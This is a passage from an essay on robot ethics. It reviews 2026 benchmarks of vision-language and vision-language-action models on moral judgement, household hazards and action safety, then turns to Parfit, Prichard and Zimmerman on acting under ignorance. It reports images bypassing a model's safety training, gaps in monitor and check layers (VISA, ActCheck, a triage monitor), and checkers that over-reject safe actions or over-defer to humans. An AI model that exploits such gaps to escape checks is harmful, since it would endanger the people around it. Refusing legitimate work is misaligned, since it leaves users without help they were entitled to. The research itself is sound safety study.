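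For most models, the results with captions were close to those with text, so the extra detail in a picture probably did not cause the different results with pictures. The responses of Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini also varied much less with pictures. LLaVA-v1.6-34B answered yes about 10% of the time in text and almost always with pictures, whatever the numbers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picture bypassed its safety training, but they had chosen this model because it had little safety training. It may instead tend to answer yes to questions about pictures.

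Pictures also changed the effect of other moral distinctions. Having to use one person's death as the means to save others multiplied LLaMA's odds of saying yes by about 0.66 in text and 1.06 with pictures, so its reluctance disappeared. A benefit to the decision-maker lowered LLaVA's odds of saying yes in text, multiplying them by about 0.84, but raised them with pictures, multiplying them by about 1.58.

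In text, the models also strongly preferred saving humans to animals, the young to the old and civilians to criminals. With pictures, these preferences nearly disappeared. Some of this change may be welcome, since in text the models had also preferred women to men and the less educated to the well educated, and many people would be glad to see a robot ignore sex and education. But it is harder to defend a robot that barely prefers saving a person to saving a sheep.

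There were two exceptions. Gemini-2.5-flash remained sensitive to the numbers in all three formats, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Yang and colleagues conclude that not every model that takes images has the problem and that better training could address it. That seems right, though size alone is evidently not enough, because LLaMA, the largest of the four models whose size is public, was not one of the exceptions.

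### The same facts and a different verdict

If the models had been unable to read the printed text, this would be an ordinary case of bad input. Yang and colleagues checked by having them copy it out. On the samples that varied only the numbers, every model's copy was at least 95% similar to the original. (On another set, which also varied race, sex and profession, GPT-4o-mini managed only 67%, partly because refusals to copy counted as failures, so its results there are harder to interpret.)

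In Briggs's thought experiment, the reasoner is sound and its input is false. Here the input was true and legible, and the verdict changed with the format. Write d_T for a true description of a situation given as text and d_I for the same description given as a picture. A correct reasoner R would return the right verdict V for both:

R(d_T) = R(d_I) = V.

If a model judges the same dilemma differently in words and in an image, at least one of its judgements is wrong. A good score on a written ethics test is therefore weaker evidence of how a robot will act than it seems, even if the robot's cameras and image software work without error.

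Briggs's diagnosis may still apply. A model that can copy out a sentence on request may not make full use of it when asked for a one-word verdict. The number of victims might then never have reached whatever part of the network produced the answer, much as the unmapped cemetery never reached the governor's rules. The test can't distinguish this from a failure to weigh numbers that did arrive, because the network has no blackboard to inspect.

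The caption results suggest that having the robot describe the scene in words before judging it could help. This worked for most of the models in the experiment, but they could copy the words from the picture. A robot in a kitchen would have to work out the description itself.

Yang and colleagues explain their results by analogy with human psychology, where some researchers distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow deliberation. They propose that pictures trigger something like the fast kind. The experiment does not test this directly, and its yes-or-no answers prevented written deliberation in every format.

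The researchers also argue that safety training on text fails to carry over to images, citing Gemini-2.5-flash, which refused fewer dilemmas when it saw pictures. On one set of samples, its refusals fell from 0.55% in text to 0.06% with images. That is a large relative drop, but the model refused only about one dilemma in 200 even in text, so refusals played little part in its responses to begin with. The researchers had also set its adjustable safety filters to block nothing.

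### When pictures help

Another test gave a more favourable result for strong models. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-MoralBench*, a benchmark that they later extended to newer models, started from 116 short descriptions of moral violations that psychologists use in research. They had GPT-4o write ten versions of each, with different people and places, and turned the resulting 1,160 scenarios into pictures in which the main character speaks through a speech bubble. The models had to say whether the behaviour was wrong, classify the kind of wrong, and choose between a moral and an immoral line for the character. Yan and colleagues also ran the test with written descriptions in place of the pictures. The overall scores for some of the models were:

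| Model | With pictures | With text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.771 | 0.728 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.650 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-40B | 0.520 | 0.522 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-8B | 0.476 | 0.681 |

Guessing would score 0.381. The strongest models did slightly better with pictures, probably because a picture supplies context, such as where people are and how they look. mPLUG-Owl2-8B lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing with pictures.

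This fits the exceptions in the Moral Dilemma Simulation fairly well. A Gemini model coped with pictures in both studies, and mainly weaker models did worse with them. But the tasks differ too much to conclude that GPT-5 would have weighed the numbers of victims properly, since a model can recognise a familiar kind of wrong without comparing seven deaths with seventy.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can see wrongdoing. In the task of judging whether behaviour is wrong, the wrong and acceptable versions of a scenario share one picture and differ only in the words in the speech bubble. A model could therefore do well from those words alone, but a robot will mostly meet people who do not say what they are doing wrong.

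Yan and colleagues used the two formats to classify errors. They counted a visual error if a model was right with the text but wrong with the picture, and a moral reasoning error if it was wrong with both. This is essentially the check suggested earlier for accidents, which was to rerun the reasoner on corrected inputs. By this measure, larger and newer models in a series made fewer visual errors but about as many moral ones, which would mean that the interface has been improving rather than the moral reasoning.

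The Moral Dilemma Simulation casts some doubt on this method. If a model reads a picture correctly but gives a different judgement because the case is shown as a picture, the method wrongly records a visual error. The check is less conclusive for a vision-language model than for a separate reasoner, because replacing the picture with text changes the format as well as the facts, while correcting a separate reasoner's input changes only the facts.

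Letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reliably solve the problem either. The reasoning version of InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.622, compared with 0.564 for the ordinary version, but the reasoning version of GLM-4.1V-9B scored slightly lower than the ordinary one. In the three reasoning models that Yan and colleagues examined, the reasoning was longer on average when the answer was wrong. Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so this does not show that long reasoning causes errors.

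### Whether the picture affects the judgement

A model can reach an acceptable verdict without using the picture. To detect this, we need to know which evidence people relied on. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides this information for 8,444 generated pictures paired with 21,977 written actions, usually several to a picture. Three people rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5, and recorded whether their rating depended on the text, the picture or both.

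In one example, someone who feels overheated accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The written description sounds risky, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight, and people rated the action as neutral. If the action were instead pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, the description alone would be enough to judge it wrong.

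Park and colleagues tested whether models rank actions that share a picture in the same order as people do. They used only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least one point. Guessing would get 50% of these right, and one human rater agreed with the other two about 72% of the time. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 53% and 62%, depending on the model and the prompt. This weakness did not show on a more common measure, which also compares actions across different pictures and on which every model scored at least 0.93 out of 1.

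The models did little better than chance on the hardest pairs, in which people had judged one action from the picture alone and the other from the picture and text together. This might be because the models treat a picture as either decisive or irrelevant, and have trouble when it changes the meaning of the words.

Park and colleagues then had the models explain their ratings, and used another model to classify which evidence each explanation depended on. Describing the picture was not enough to count as depending on it. For actions that people had judged at least partly from the picture, between 54% and 79% of the explanations relied on the text alone or had no clear basis. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest figure, although it almost never invented visual details. It could apparently describe a picture accurately without using it to judge the action.

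The classifying model agreed with human checkers on only 71.5% of a sample, so these percentages are rough. But most of the disagreements were about whether an explanation depended on the picture or on both sources, which would not affect this particular figure. The researchers also replaced pictures with a grey patch and asked again. The rating often stayed the same, even when the explanation had seemed to depend on the picture. This is direct evidence that a model's account of what it saw may not reveal what its verdict depended on.

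Pictures changed the models' verdicts too much in the Moral Dilemma Simulation and too little in Park and colleagues' test. The simulation's pictures contained no morally relevant fact that the text lacked, so the verdict should have stayed the same. In Park and colleagues' test, the pictures often contained facts that the written action lacked, so the verdict should have changed.

The second kind closely resembles Briggs's worry. Suppose a robot is told to pour water into a pan, and the pan contains burning oil. The instruction sounds harmless, and a model that judges mainly by the words will approve it even if it could describe the flames. The relevant fact is in the system but has too little influence on the decision, as when M1 drove into the red tower.

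Park and colleagues point out that the human ratings are not a standard of moral truth. The raters were English speakers in the United States and Britain, and people may be wrong about what influenced their own judgements. Still, agreement with such people is a reasonable minimum for a robot that will work in their homes.

### Noticing a risk and complying with a rule

IS-Bench is closer to running a household than judging a picture is, because the model's choices change the scene. It has 161 household scenarios containing 388 safety risks, some of which appear only as the robot acts. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may have to open a cabinet before it can see that the plate is stained. It must wipe the plate before putting the apple on it. Lu and colleagues check this when the robot places the apple, so a robot that wipes the plate afterwards fails, even though the kitchen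 looks fine at the end.

About a quarter of the risks call for a precaution before an action, such as moving an oil bottle away from a burner before lighting it. The rest require something afterwards, such as turning the burner off. Lu and colleagues tested each model with a general reminder to consider hazards, with an instruction to list the risks before planning, and with the exact safety conditions for the task. For GPT-4o, the results were:

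| | General reminder | List the risks first | Exact conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 81.3% | 53.8% | 76.3% |
| Tasks completed safely | 33.8% | 33.8% | 67.5% |
| Triggered safety conditions met | 61.5% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Those due before an action | 16.7% | 44.8% | 94.1% |
| Those due after an action | 81.5% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

With only a general reminder, GPT-4o completed most tasks but did fewer than half of those safely. It usually turned things off, but it took only about one in six of the necessary precautions. When it was told exactly which precautions to take, it took nearly all of them. Its main difficulty was therefore identifying the risks, since it could usually follow a stated rule.

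Instructing one model to list the risks led it to take more precautions but also to fail more tasks, so the share it completed safely did not change. The same instruction raised the share of tasks Gemini-2.5-pro completed safely from 42.5% to 52.5%. On average across the models, listing the risks raised the share of conditions met by 9.3 percentage points and lowered the share of tasks completed by 9.4 points.

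The comparison does not establish that the models reason well but see badly, although Briggs's argument might lead one to expect this. A robot may light a burner next to an oil bottle because it never registered the bottle, or because it did but failed to think of fire. A stated condition such as "no flammable materials near the stove" fixes both problems, because it tells the model where to look and why the bottle matters. The person who writes the condition has already picked out the morally relevant feature, which is the role Barbara Herman gives to rules of moral salience.

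In one of their further tests, Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the visible objects that the robot could handle. The boxes didn't indicate that anything was dangerous, yet the share of risks that models could name before planning rose by 13.5 percentage points on average, and from 47.8% to 65.7% for Gemini-2.5-pro. This suggests that at least part of the problem was that the models failed to find the objects or attend to them before any reasoning about danger.

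In another test, the researchers gave the models an accurate written description of where everything was at the start. With it, the models completed tasks safely and took precautions clearly more often. The description helped less with duties that follow an action, such as turning off a burner, probably because a model can infer from the record of its actions that the burner is still on. The researchers warn that the description may give the hazard away. Someone who reads "there is an oil bottle on the stove" may wonder why it is mentioned, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models had failed to see the bottle.

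The models were also tested with captions they wrote themselves. These did not help, and most models, including GPT-4o, named fewer of the risks with them. In the Moral Dilemma Simulation, captions had brought most models close to their performance in text, probably because the crucial facts were printed in the picture. Here the model had to choose what to mention. A caption such as "a tidy kitchen with a stove and some bottles" is accurate but omits how far the nearest bottle is from the burner, which the model needs to know to judge the risk.

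GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-pro are now old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current planner would make these mistakes. The distinction between noticing and complying is more likely to last, and tests on newer models support it.

### Planning with perfect information

One such test, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), gives language models a structured text description of a house instead of camera images, so they cannot misperceive the scene. The description lists every object with properties such as "metal", "dirty" or "switched on". The scenes are much larger than those in IS-Bench, with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards.

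In the first part, the models judge whether a single action is safe. Gemini-3-pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe actions. In the second part, the models plan a whole task, such as microwaving a slice of potato when the microwave has a metal spoon in it and the plate is dirty. With ordinary examples and no safety guidance, Gemini-3-pro completed 93.4% of the tasks but only 35.8% safely. With examples of safe plans, written safety guidelines and an instruction to check its plan for hazards, it completed 78.2% safely. No other model reached 65%.

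Some of the gap between the two parts arises because one mistake makes a whole plan unsafe. If a model had a 99.2% chance of catching each of 12 hazards, independently of the others, it would avoid all 12 in about 91% of its plans (0.992¹²). With ordinary examples, only 37% of Gemini-3-pro's plans were free of hazards, so this effect explains little of the shortfall. With all the help, 85% were free of hazards, which is fairly close to 91%.

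The more important difference seems to be that in the first part somebody asks the model whether an action is safe, while during planning it has to check for safety without being asked. In both cases it has the same information that metal does not belong in a microwave.

Briggs's argument does not cover this failure. The description was complete and true, and the model usually judged a dangerous action correctly when asked. Briggs assumes that the robot consults its ethical reasoner about what it is going to do, as the ethical governor's design ensures. When one model does everything, nothing guarantees that it will consult its ethical knowledge.

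One could restore the guarantee by having the model check each action separately before the robot carries it out. But Gemini-3-pro also rejected 22.7% of the safe actions. The average task takes about 22 steps, so a checker with this error rate would reject roughly five harmless steps per task. The number might be lower in practice, since the test probably contains more borderline cases than ordinary housework does.

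The scores for whole plans also count minor and serious lapses equally. A plan is unsafe even if the robot only leaves a cupboard open. For Gemini-3-pro with all the help, 62% of the unsafe tasks were unsafe only because of the state the robot left the house in. Some of these lapses may have been trivial, but this group also includes leaving a stove on.

Farag and colleagues deliberately left out perception to isolate reasoning about safety, and they say their results do not show that a robot is ready for use. Their test therefore complements IS-Bench. A robot that had to find the 96 objects with its own cameras would presumably do worse, since it could make the same planning mistakes and also fail to see objects such as the spoon.

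### A second model as a monitor

Another option is to have a separate model watch the robot and raise the alarm. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests such monitors on 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous at home, some from a physics simulator and the rest from a video generator. People marked three moments in each video: when the robot visibly starts towards the danger, the point of no return, and the impact. A useful warning has to come after the robot starts towards the danger and at least 200 milliseconds before the point of no return.

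Timing matters for scoring as well as safety. Every video contains a hazard, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would detect them all. Pu and colleagues therefore count a warning as premature if the robot has not yet started towards the danger. People also find these moments hard to identify. The two annotators differed enough on 238 videos that the researchers had those videos annotated again.

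Pu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They report that current models often miss the crucial object, locate events in time poorly, and have difficulty reasoning about what physically causes harm. The first is a failure to see, and the third is much closer to a failure of reasoning, so a monitor seems to have both of the problems that were hard to separate in IS-Bench.

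A large model may also take too long to answer. Pu and colleagues therefore propose pairing it with a small, fast model that labels the scene green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot at once, and a yellow one sends the last few moments of video to the large model, which reasons about them while the small model keeps monitoring the scene. Pu and colleagues report that this gives a good balance between speed and accuracy.

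This brings back the division into parts that a single model was supposed to make unnecessary. It also brings back a familiar weakness, because the larger model receives only the cases that the small one flags as doubtful. If the small model gives a green label to a metal bowl on its way into the microwave, the larger model never receives the case, even if it would have judged it correctly.

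## From a correct judgement to the wrong movement

A robot with the right facts and the right verdict still has to move. Suppose the operator in the soda-can room tells the robot to knock down his green tower, which stands next to the absent owner's red one. The robot identifies both towers, looks up their owners and correctly concludes that it may knock down the green tower but must leave the red one alone. The red tower could still fall, for any of three reasons:

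- The verdict is not passed on. The software that drives the wheels takes no account of which tower the robot decided on, and heads for the red one.
- The chosen action is not feasible, or it comes too late. The robot decides to drive between the towers, but the gap is narrower than its body. Or it decides to stop when it is already touching the red tower.
- The motors carry out the action badly. The robot heads for the green tower and a wheel slips.

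Several 2026 studies provide evidence about these failures. None tested an ethical reasoner on a moving robot, so how much they show about ethical action depends on how closely their tasks resemble it.

### Instructions that barely change the movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements directly. A designer could use a vision-language model to choose an action and send that choice to a VLA in words, such as "knock down the green tower". The choice would then affect the robot's behaviour only to the extent that the VLA responds to the words.

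Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, measured this response in a simulated tabletop environment. They kept the picture and the robot's position fixed and changed only the instruction, for instance from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They then compared the next movements, a and a′, that the VLA produced for the two instructions. Each movement is a list of seven numbers, and the difference between them is

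D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖,

where σ is the usual spread of each number. Small differences also appear when someone merely rewords an instruction. Jin and colleagues therefore counted a movement as changed only if D exceeded the value that 95% of harmless rewordings stayed below. By construction, about 5% of rewordings count as changes. The results for 600 examples of each kind were:

| VLA | What the new instruction changed | Movement changed |
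|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | The name of the object | 6.8% |
| OpenVLA | The object's described position, such as "to the right of the black bowl" | 7.7% |
| Octo | The name of the object | 42.7% |
| Octo | The object's described position | 37.5% |

Telling OpenVLA to fetch a different object changed its movement hardly more often than telling it to fetch the same object in other words.

The instructions were clear enough for a separate vision-language model to identify the right object in 100% of the examples with names and 95.8% of those with positions. But that model's success doesn't show that OpenVLA, a different network, had the information. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on OpenVLA's internal activations, and it could detect the change of target. They note that this shows the information was present, but not whether the part of the network that produces movements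 used it.

OpenVLA's movement changed in only two (4.5%) of the 44 examples with names where the directions to the two objects differed by more than 45 degrees. It is therefore unlikely that the movement stayed the same just because the objects stood close together and reaching for either would begin the same way. A new instruction also did not reliably redirect the arm over 20 steps.

The results for prohibitions matter most for ethics. Jin and colleagues gave OpenVLA instructions that it should not carry out. Some were blank, some were impossible, and some were negated, such as "do not pick up the black bowl". In 92.7% of cases, OpenVLA moved in nearly the same way as it did for the original, valid command. Octo did so for 70.2% of 800 prohibitions.

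Nothing of moral importance depends on which bowl the arm picks up, but the result still seems relevant, because a network that fails to follow "do not pick up the bowl" will probably also fail to follow "do not pick up the bowl, it belongs to Anna". But a designer doesn't have to send a prohibition in words. The ethical governor withholds a forbidden action, so the VLA receives no command that it could misinterpret. This doesn't help with permitted tasks, where the robot has to move and choose the right object. OpenVLA and Octo also date from 2024, and the large difference between them suggests that newer VLAs could respond much better.

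### Beliefs that don't affect the choice

Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, looked for a similar gap between what a model believes about another agent and the action it recommends. In their grid game, two agents hold levers that keep two gates open while a traveller passes through. A lever-holder can see only five cells away. It should let go if it has seen the traveller cross, but hold on if it couldn't see, because closing the gate too early would trap the traveller.

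Four small vision-language models received four to eight still pictures of each game and answered yes-or-no questions. When the lever-holder had seen the crossing, the models correctly said so between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the lever-holder. But all four always advised holding on, whatever the scenario. That advice is wrong only when the traveller has crossed and the lever-holder could see it, so a test without that case would have given the models perfect scores.

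The models may not have had correct beliefs to ignore. When the lever-holder could not see the event, they correctly answered the question about what it saw only 2% to 31% of the time. They seem mostly to have reported whether the traveller crossed, not whether the lever-holder saw the crossing. The best evidence that a model had a correct belief and did not use it comes from a separate question, whether the lever-holder could see enough to know about the crossing. Gemma-4 answered this correctly in every scenario where the traveller crossed, but its advice still never changed.

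Majumdar and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They found a direction in the activations that distinguishes true from false statements about what an agent saw, and shifted the activations both ways along it. For one lever-holder, this changed the answer about what it saw in 15% to 41% of scenarios, but changed the advice about the lever in at most 6%. The models might still use the belief in some form that this method can't detect.

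Better prompts did not solve the problem. The researchers tried 12, including one that stated the rule and two with worked examples. No prompt got any model to answer correctly more than half the time both when it should have said "let go" and when it should have said "hold on". In IS-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4o took nearly all the precautions it was told to take. The difference may be due to model size, and Majumdar and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for larger models.

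This task is also practical, and holding the lever too long only delays the team. But many moral rules depend on what other people can see. For example, a robot handing someone a hot pan should first make sure she has noticed that it is hot. The answer to "should it let go?" is a verdict, however, and the models only answered questions. The experiment is therefore evidence that a fact may fail to influence a verdict, but it didn't test whether a verdict influences a movement.

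### Right about the danger, wrong about the next step

Even a verdict that reaches the rest of the system may be of little use if the robot can't work out what to do about it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces and public places. For each task, a model receives an instruction and one or more pictures, then chooses whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In tasks that show events unfolding over several pictures, it can also recover from a failed attempt or hand over to a human.

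Cui and colleagues then mark the answer in three stages. The model must choose the right type of response, identify the danger, and propose a suitable next step that the robot could carry out. If the task calls for precautions, the answer must also include at least half of those in a reference answer. On the 162 multi-picture tasks that called for precautions, three of the models did as follows:

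| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to go ahead with precautions | 114 | 112 | 137 |
| Also identified the danger | 107 | 104 | 119 |
| Also proposed suitable handling | 78 | 83 | 104 |
| Failed at the last stage | 27.1% | 20.2% | 12.6% |

The percentages count only answers that had passed the first two stages. GPT-6 Astra failed the last stage 29 times, and in 23 of these cases it proposed a wrong next step. In the other six, its only error was listing too few precautions.

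When the right response was to refuse, far fewer failures followed the same two stages, 1.9% for GPT-6 Astra and none for the other two. This is expected because a robot that refuses has little left to plan. A test that covers only whether an act is permissible will therefore miss most of this problem. To hand over a knife safely, a robot has to know that the blade is dangerous and that the handover is allowed, and it also has to turn the knife round before it extends its arm.

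A robot could avoid bad handling by calling a human. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on about 40,000 safety examples, and its overall score on the multi-picture tasks rose from 13.1% to 27.4%. But the model also handed over to a human in 55.6% of the cases where the robot could have recovered by itself, up from 7.1%. A human may arrive too late to save a glass beaker that is slipping off the edge of a stand.

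This is a safety test, and some of its tasks involve requests with harmful aims, so it is closer to ethics than choosing between bowls. Its evidence about action is more limited, because no robot moved. The models wrote answers about computer-generated pictures, and GPT-5 marked the answers. On a sample of 100 answers to multi-picture tasks, its marks agreed with those of human experts 93% of the time. A step counted as feasible if GPT-5 considered it feasible. For a real robot, the knife might be out of reach or too slippery to turn, so the test can't detect every infeasible plan. GPT-5 could also have marked some workable plans as wrong because they differed from the reference answer.

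### Late decisions and clumsy execution

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, describe Thea, a system in which a vision-language model controlled real robots by calling tools such as "navigate to" and "pick up". The tasks were practical, such as putting objects in a basket or fetching a drink.

Thea passes every decision through a language model, and Wang and colleagues say that it does not yet act in real time. The delay matters whenever the scene can change. A robot that moves at half a metre per second and takes two seconds to reach a decision travels a metre before it has decided. A correct decision to stop for a child may therefore come too late.

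Motor errors are also common. According to Wang and colleagues, today's best control policies succeed at a single step about 80% to 90% of the time. At 80%, a robot completes a five-step task without a mistake only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if the steps are independent. Thea therefore uses a second model to check each manipulation from the camera images, and retries any that the model classifies as failed. Wang and colleagues calculate that allowing up to five attempts per step would raise the five-step success rate to 91%.

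A robot can finish a task by trying again, but that won't undo damage such as a broken vase. Suppose a task has five steps, each with an 80% chance of success. A robot that tries each step once makes one failed attempt on average. If it repeats each step until it succeeds, it averages 1.25 failed attempts, so it will complete far more tasks but have slightly more opportunities to knock something over. The ethics often depend on how a robot fails, which a success rate doesn't measure.

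The judging model also makes mistakes. In a test on 90 moments from robot runs, it wrongly classified 6.7% of the failed actions and 13.3% of the unfinished ones as successful. These errors can affect later decisions, because Thea updates its record of where things are when the judging model confirms an action. Suppose the robot leaves a knife on the floor where a toddler plays instead of putting it in a drawer, and the judging model wrongly confirms the action. The record now lists the knife as in the drawer. Because the motor error has led to a false input, even a perfect ethical reasoner that relied on the record would find no reason to keep the toddler away.

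### Checks between the decision and the motors

Engineers can put a check between the model and the motors. The ethical governor was an early example. Jin and colleagues propose a more modern one, called VISA, in which a separate vision-language model identifies the target of the instruction, whether that target exists, and which actions the instruction rules out. VISA blocks the movement if the robot should not carry out the instruction. It reduced the share of invalid instructions that OpenVLA carried out from 92.7% to 2.8%, while still allowing 94% of normal commands.

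This is a large improvement for a check that leaves the VLA itself unchanged. VISA was less effective when Jin and colleagues used 300 invalid instructions that did not follow fixed templates, such as indirectly worded prohibitions, and it let 22% of them through. Simply asking the vision-language model whether to proceed let 13% through and blocked fewer normal commands. Combining the two methods stopped all 300 but also blocked about 8% of normal commands.

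A further component, ActCheck, tests whether the arm is about to move towards the right object. If the gripper is at p_e, the intended object at p_t and a competing object at p_w, and v is the direction of the planned movement, ActCheck approves the movement only if

cos(v, p_t − p_e) − cos(v, p_w − p_e) > δ,

where δ is a small margin. The movement must point more clearly towards the intended object than towards the other one. When instructions described the object by its position, ActCheck flagged 45.5% of OpenVLA's movements.

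Passing the check does not guarantee good behaviour later. In one version, the software proposes several movements and carries out only one that ActCheck approves. Yet when Jin and colleagues followed the arm for 100 steps and used a separate measure, they found that the rate at which it approached the wrong object had fallen only from 72% to 60%. They state that ActCheck covers only the direction of movement, not whether a grasp is feasible, whether the arm will collide with something, what happens on contact, or whether the robot will complete the task. An arm heading straight for the green tower would pass even if its elbow were about to hit the red one.

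ActCheck also needs the positions of the gripper and both objects, and the identity of the intended object. A simulator can supply the positions exactly, but a robot in a kitchen must work them out from its sensors. Jin and colleagues also used recordings of real robots, but these lacked the reliable object information that a strict test of this kind needs. If the software mistakes the red tower for the green one, p_t will be the red tower's position, and ActCheck will approve a movement towards the red tower and flag a movement towards the green one. Briggs's premise that a robot must produce its own description therefore applies to ActCheck as much as to the ethical reasoner.

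Thea's safety filter needs much less information. Before the robot's base moves, ordinary code takes a fresh laser reading of the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of four directions. It blocks the movement if no direction is clear enough, and shortens a movement that would go too far. The language model can't bypass or override this check. A similar filter would probably have kept Briggs's M1 from driving into the red tower, whatever the operator said, and it wouldn't have needed to identify the tower's colour or owner.

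The filter would also have stopped M1 from knocking down the green tower, which M1 was allowed to do. To let that movement through, the filter would have to know which tower was in front of the robot and who owned it, so it would need the same facts as the ethical reasoner and could get them wrong in the same ways. Even its distance readings may be wrong or out of date. A laser may miss a glass door, and a reading taken before the robot moves will not include someone who steps into its path afterwards.

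The problem with inputs therefore affects every check, but some more than others. The filter relies on distance, which is easy to measure, and a laser will often be right when a camera is wrong. VISA relies on a model that processes the same scene as the VLA and may misinterpret it in the same way. Because the filter uses such simple facts, it can enforce only simple rules. It can't distinguish a wall from a child, and it covers the base but not the arm. Wang and colleagues list force limits and safety around people among the problems they have left open. A limit on how hard the arm can push would need little more than a force sensor and would protect people whom the robot fails to recognise, but it would not prevent harms that involve little force, such as handing a patient somebody else's tablets.

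## Whether acting on false information is unethical

Suppose a care robot gives a patient somebody else's tablets because a smudge made it misread the label. Its rule is to give patients only their own tablets, and it applied the rule correctly to the name it read. People might disagree about whether the robot acted unethically or only made a mistake. Whether Briggs is right to conclude that a correct ethical reasoner is not enough for ethical behaviour therefore depends partly on what "ethical" means.

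### Facts, beliefs and evidence

In *On What Matters*, the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes several senses of "wrong". The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions and discusses them. An act is

- wrong relative to the facts if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts
- wrong relative to beliefs if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true
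- wrong relative to the evidence if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and these beliefs were true.

An act is right in one of these senses if it is not wrong in that sense.

In the magazine's example, a man takes candy from a baby for his own amusement, unaware that it contains a deadly poison. He acts wrongly relative to his beliefs but not relative to the facts, since he has saved the baby's life. A kinder man notices that the candy is marked "POISONOUS TO INFANTS", fails to draw the obvious conclusion and lets the baby keep it. He acts rightly relative to his beliefs but wrongly relative to the evidence and the facts.

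The beliefs in these definitions are about facts, not about morality, so a robot that obeys a bad ethical rule can still act wrongly relative to its beliefs. Parfit adds a fourth sense of "wrong" for acts the agent believes to be wrong, but it makes no difference here because Briggs's reasoner has the ethics right.

### The driver and the doctor

Philosophers have long disagreed about which sense determines what a person ought to do. H. A. Prichard addressed the question in his 1932 lecture *Duty and Ignorance of Fact*. W. D. Ross, who had believed that duty depends on the facts, reproduces Prichard's argument in his Gifford lecture *The General Nature of What Is Right* and says that it changed his mind.

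Prichard considers a driver about to turn from a side road into a main road. We think the driver ought to slow down to protect other people in case there is traffic, even if the main road turns out to be empty. But if duty depended on the facts, he would have a duty to slow down only if there was traffic, and if he found the road empty, he should conclude that he had been mistaken about his duty. Prichard also points out that nobody can be certain what an action will cause, so if duty depended on the facts, nobody could ever know that they had a particular duty.

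G. E. Moore, who thought that duty depends on the facts, replies that a driver who fails to slow down may deserve blame, but it doesn't follow that he has done wrong, because that depends on what actually happens. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, calls this reply powerful but thinks that an example by Frank Jackson defeats it.

In Jackson's example, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes in full, a doctor called Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. The encyclopedia gives a complete cure a value of 100, a partial cure 90 and John's death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, and drug A is certain to work, the options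 are:

| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C is the cure and would do better. B has a 50% chance of being the best drug, but her choice should also depend on how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

On Moore's view, Jill does wrong by prescribing A, though nobody should blame her. But to have any chance of avoiding this supposed wrong, she would have to risk killing John over a skin complaint. She also can't act on the advice to prescribe whichever drug is the cure.

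Prichard thought that duty depends on what the agent thinks about the situation. Zimmerman objects that this would make an act right however vile it was, as long as the agent believed it was the most suitable one. It would also make it pointless to investigate before acting. Suppose Jill never read the medical literature and simply feels sure that B is the cure. Prescribing B would then be right relative to her beliefs, though it would be a reckless thing to do. Zimmerman therefore ties obligation to the evidence available to the agent. (According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a challenge from the philosopher Holly Smith later led him to revise this view significantly.)

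Zimmerman also rejects the compromise that Jill ought to do one thing in one sense of "ought" and another thing in another. She has to write one prescription, and she would still want to know which sense to follow. Other philosophers, including Parfit, think we need several senses. For a robot, it seems useful to keep at least two. A designer programming its choices has to rely on evidence, because the robot can't act on facts it has no way of knowing. But someone deciding whether to let the robot into a hospital will want to know how often patients actually get the wrong tablets.

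### Three ways to destroy a red tower

In the soda-can room, some of the three senses can apply when others do not, as in the following cases. In each one, the robot knocks down the red tower on the operator's orders.

| What happened | Relative to the facts | Relative to beliefs | Relative to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp made the tower look green, and the robot had no sign of this | Wrong | Right | Right |
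| The lamp made the tower look green, but the robot had a reliable map, which it did not consult, showing the red tower in that spot | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| The robot saw that the tower was red and did not know that the owner had just sold it to the operator | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

A robot that consults a correct reasoner and obeys it would not have acted as the robot in the last row did, because the reasoner would have forbidden the act. The other two rows are examples of Briggs's problem.

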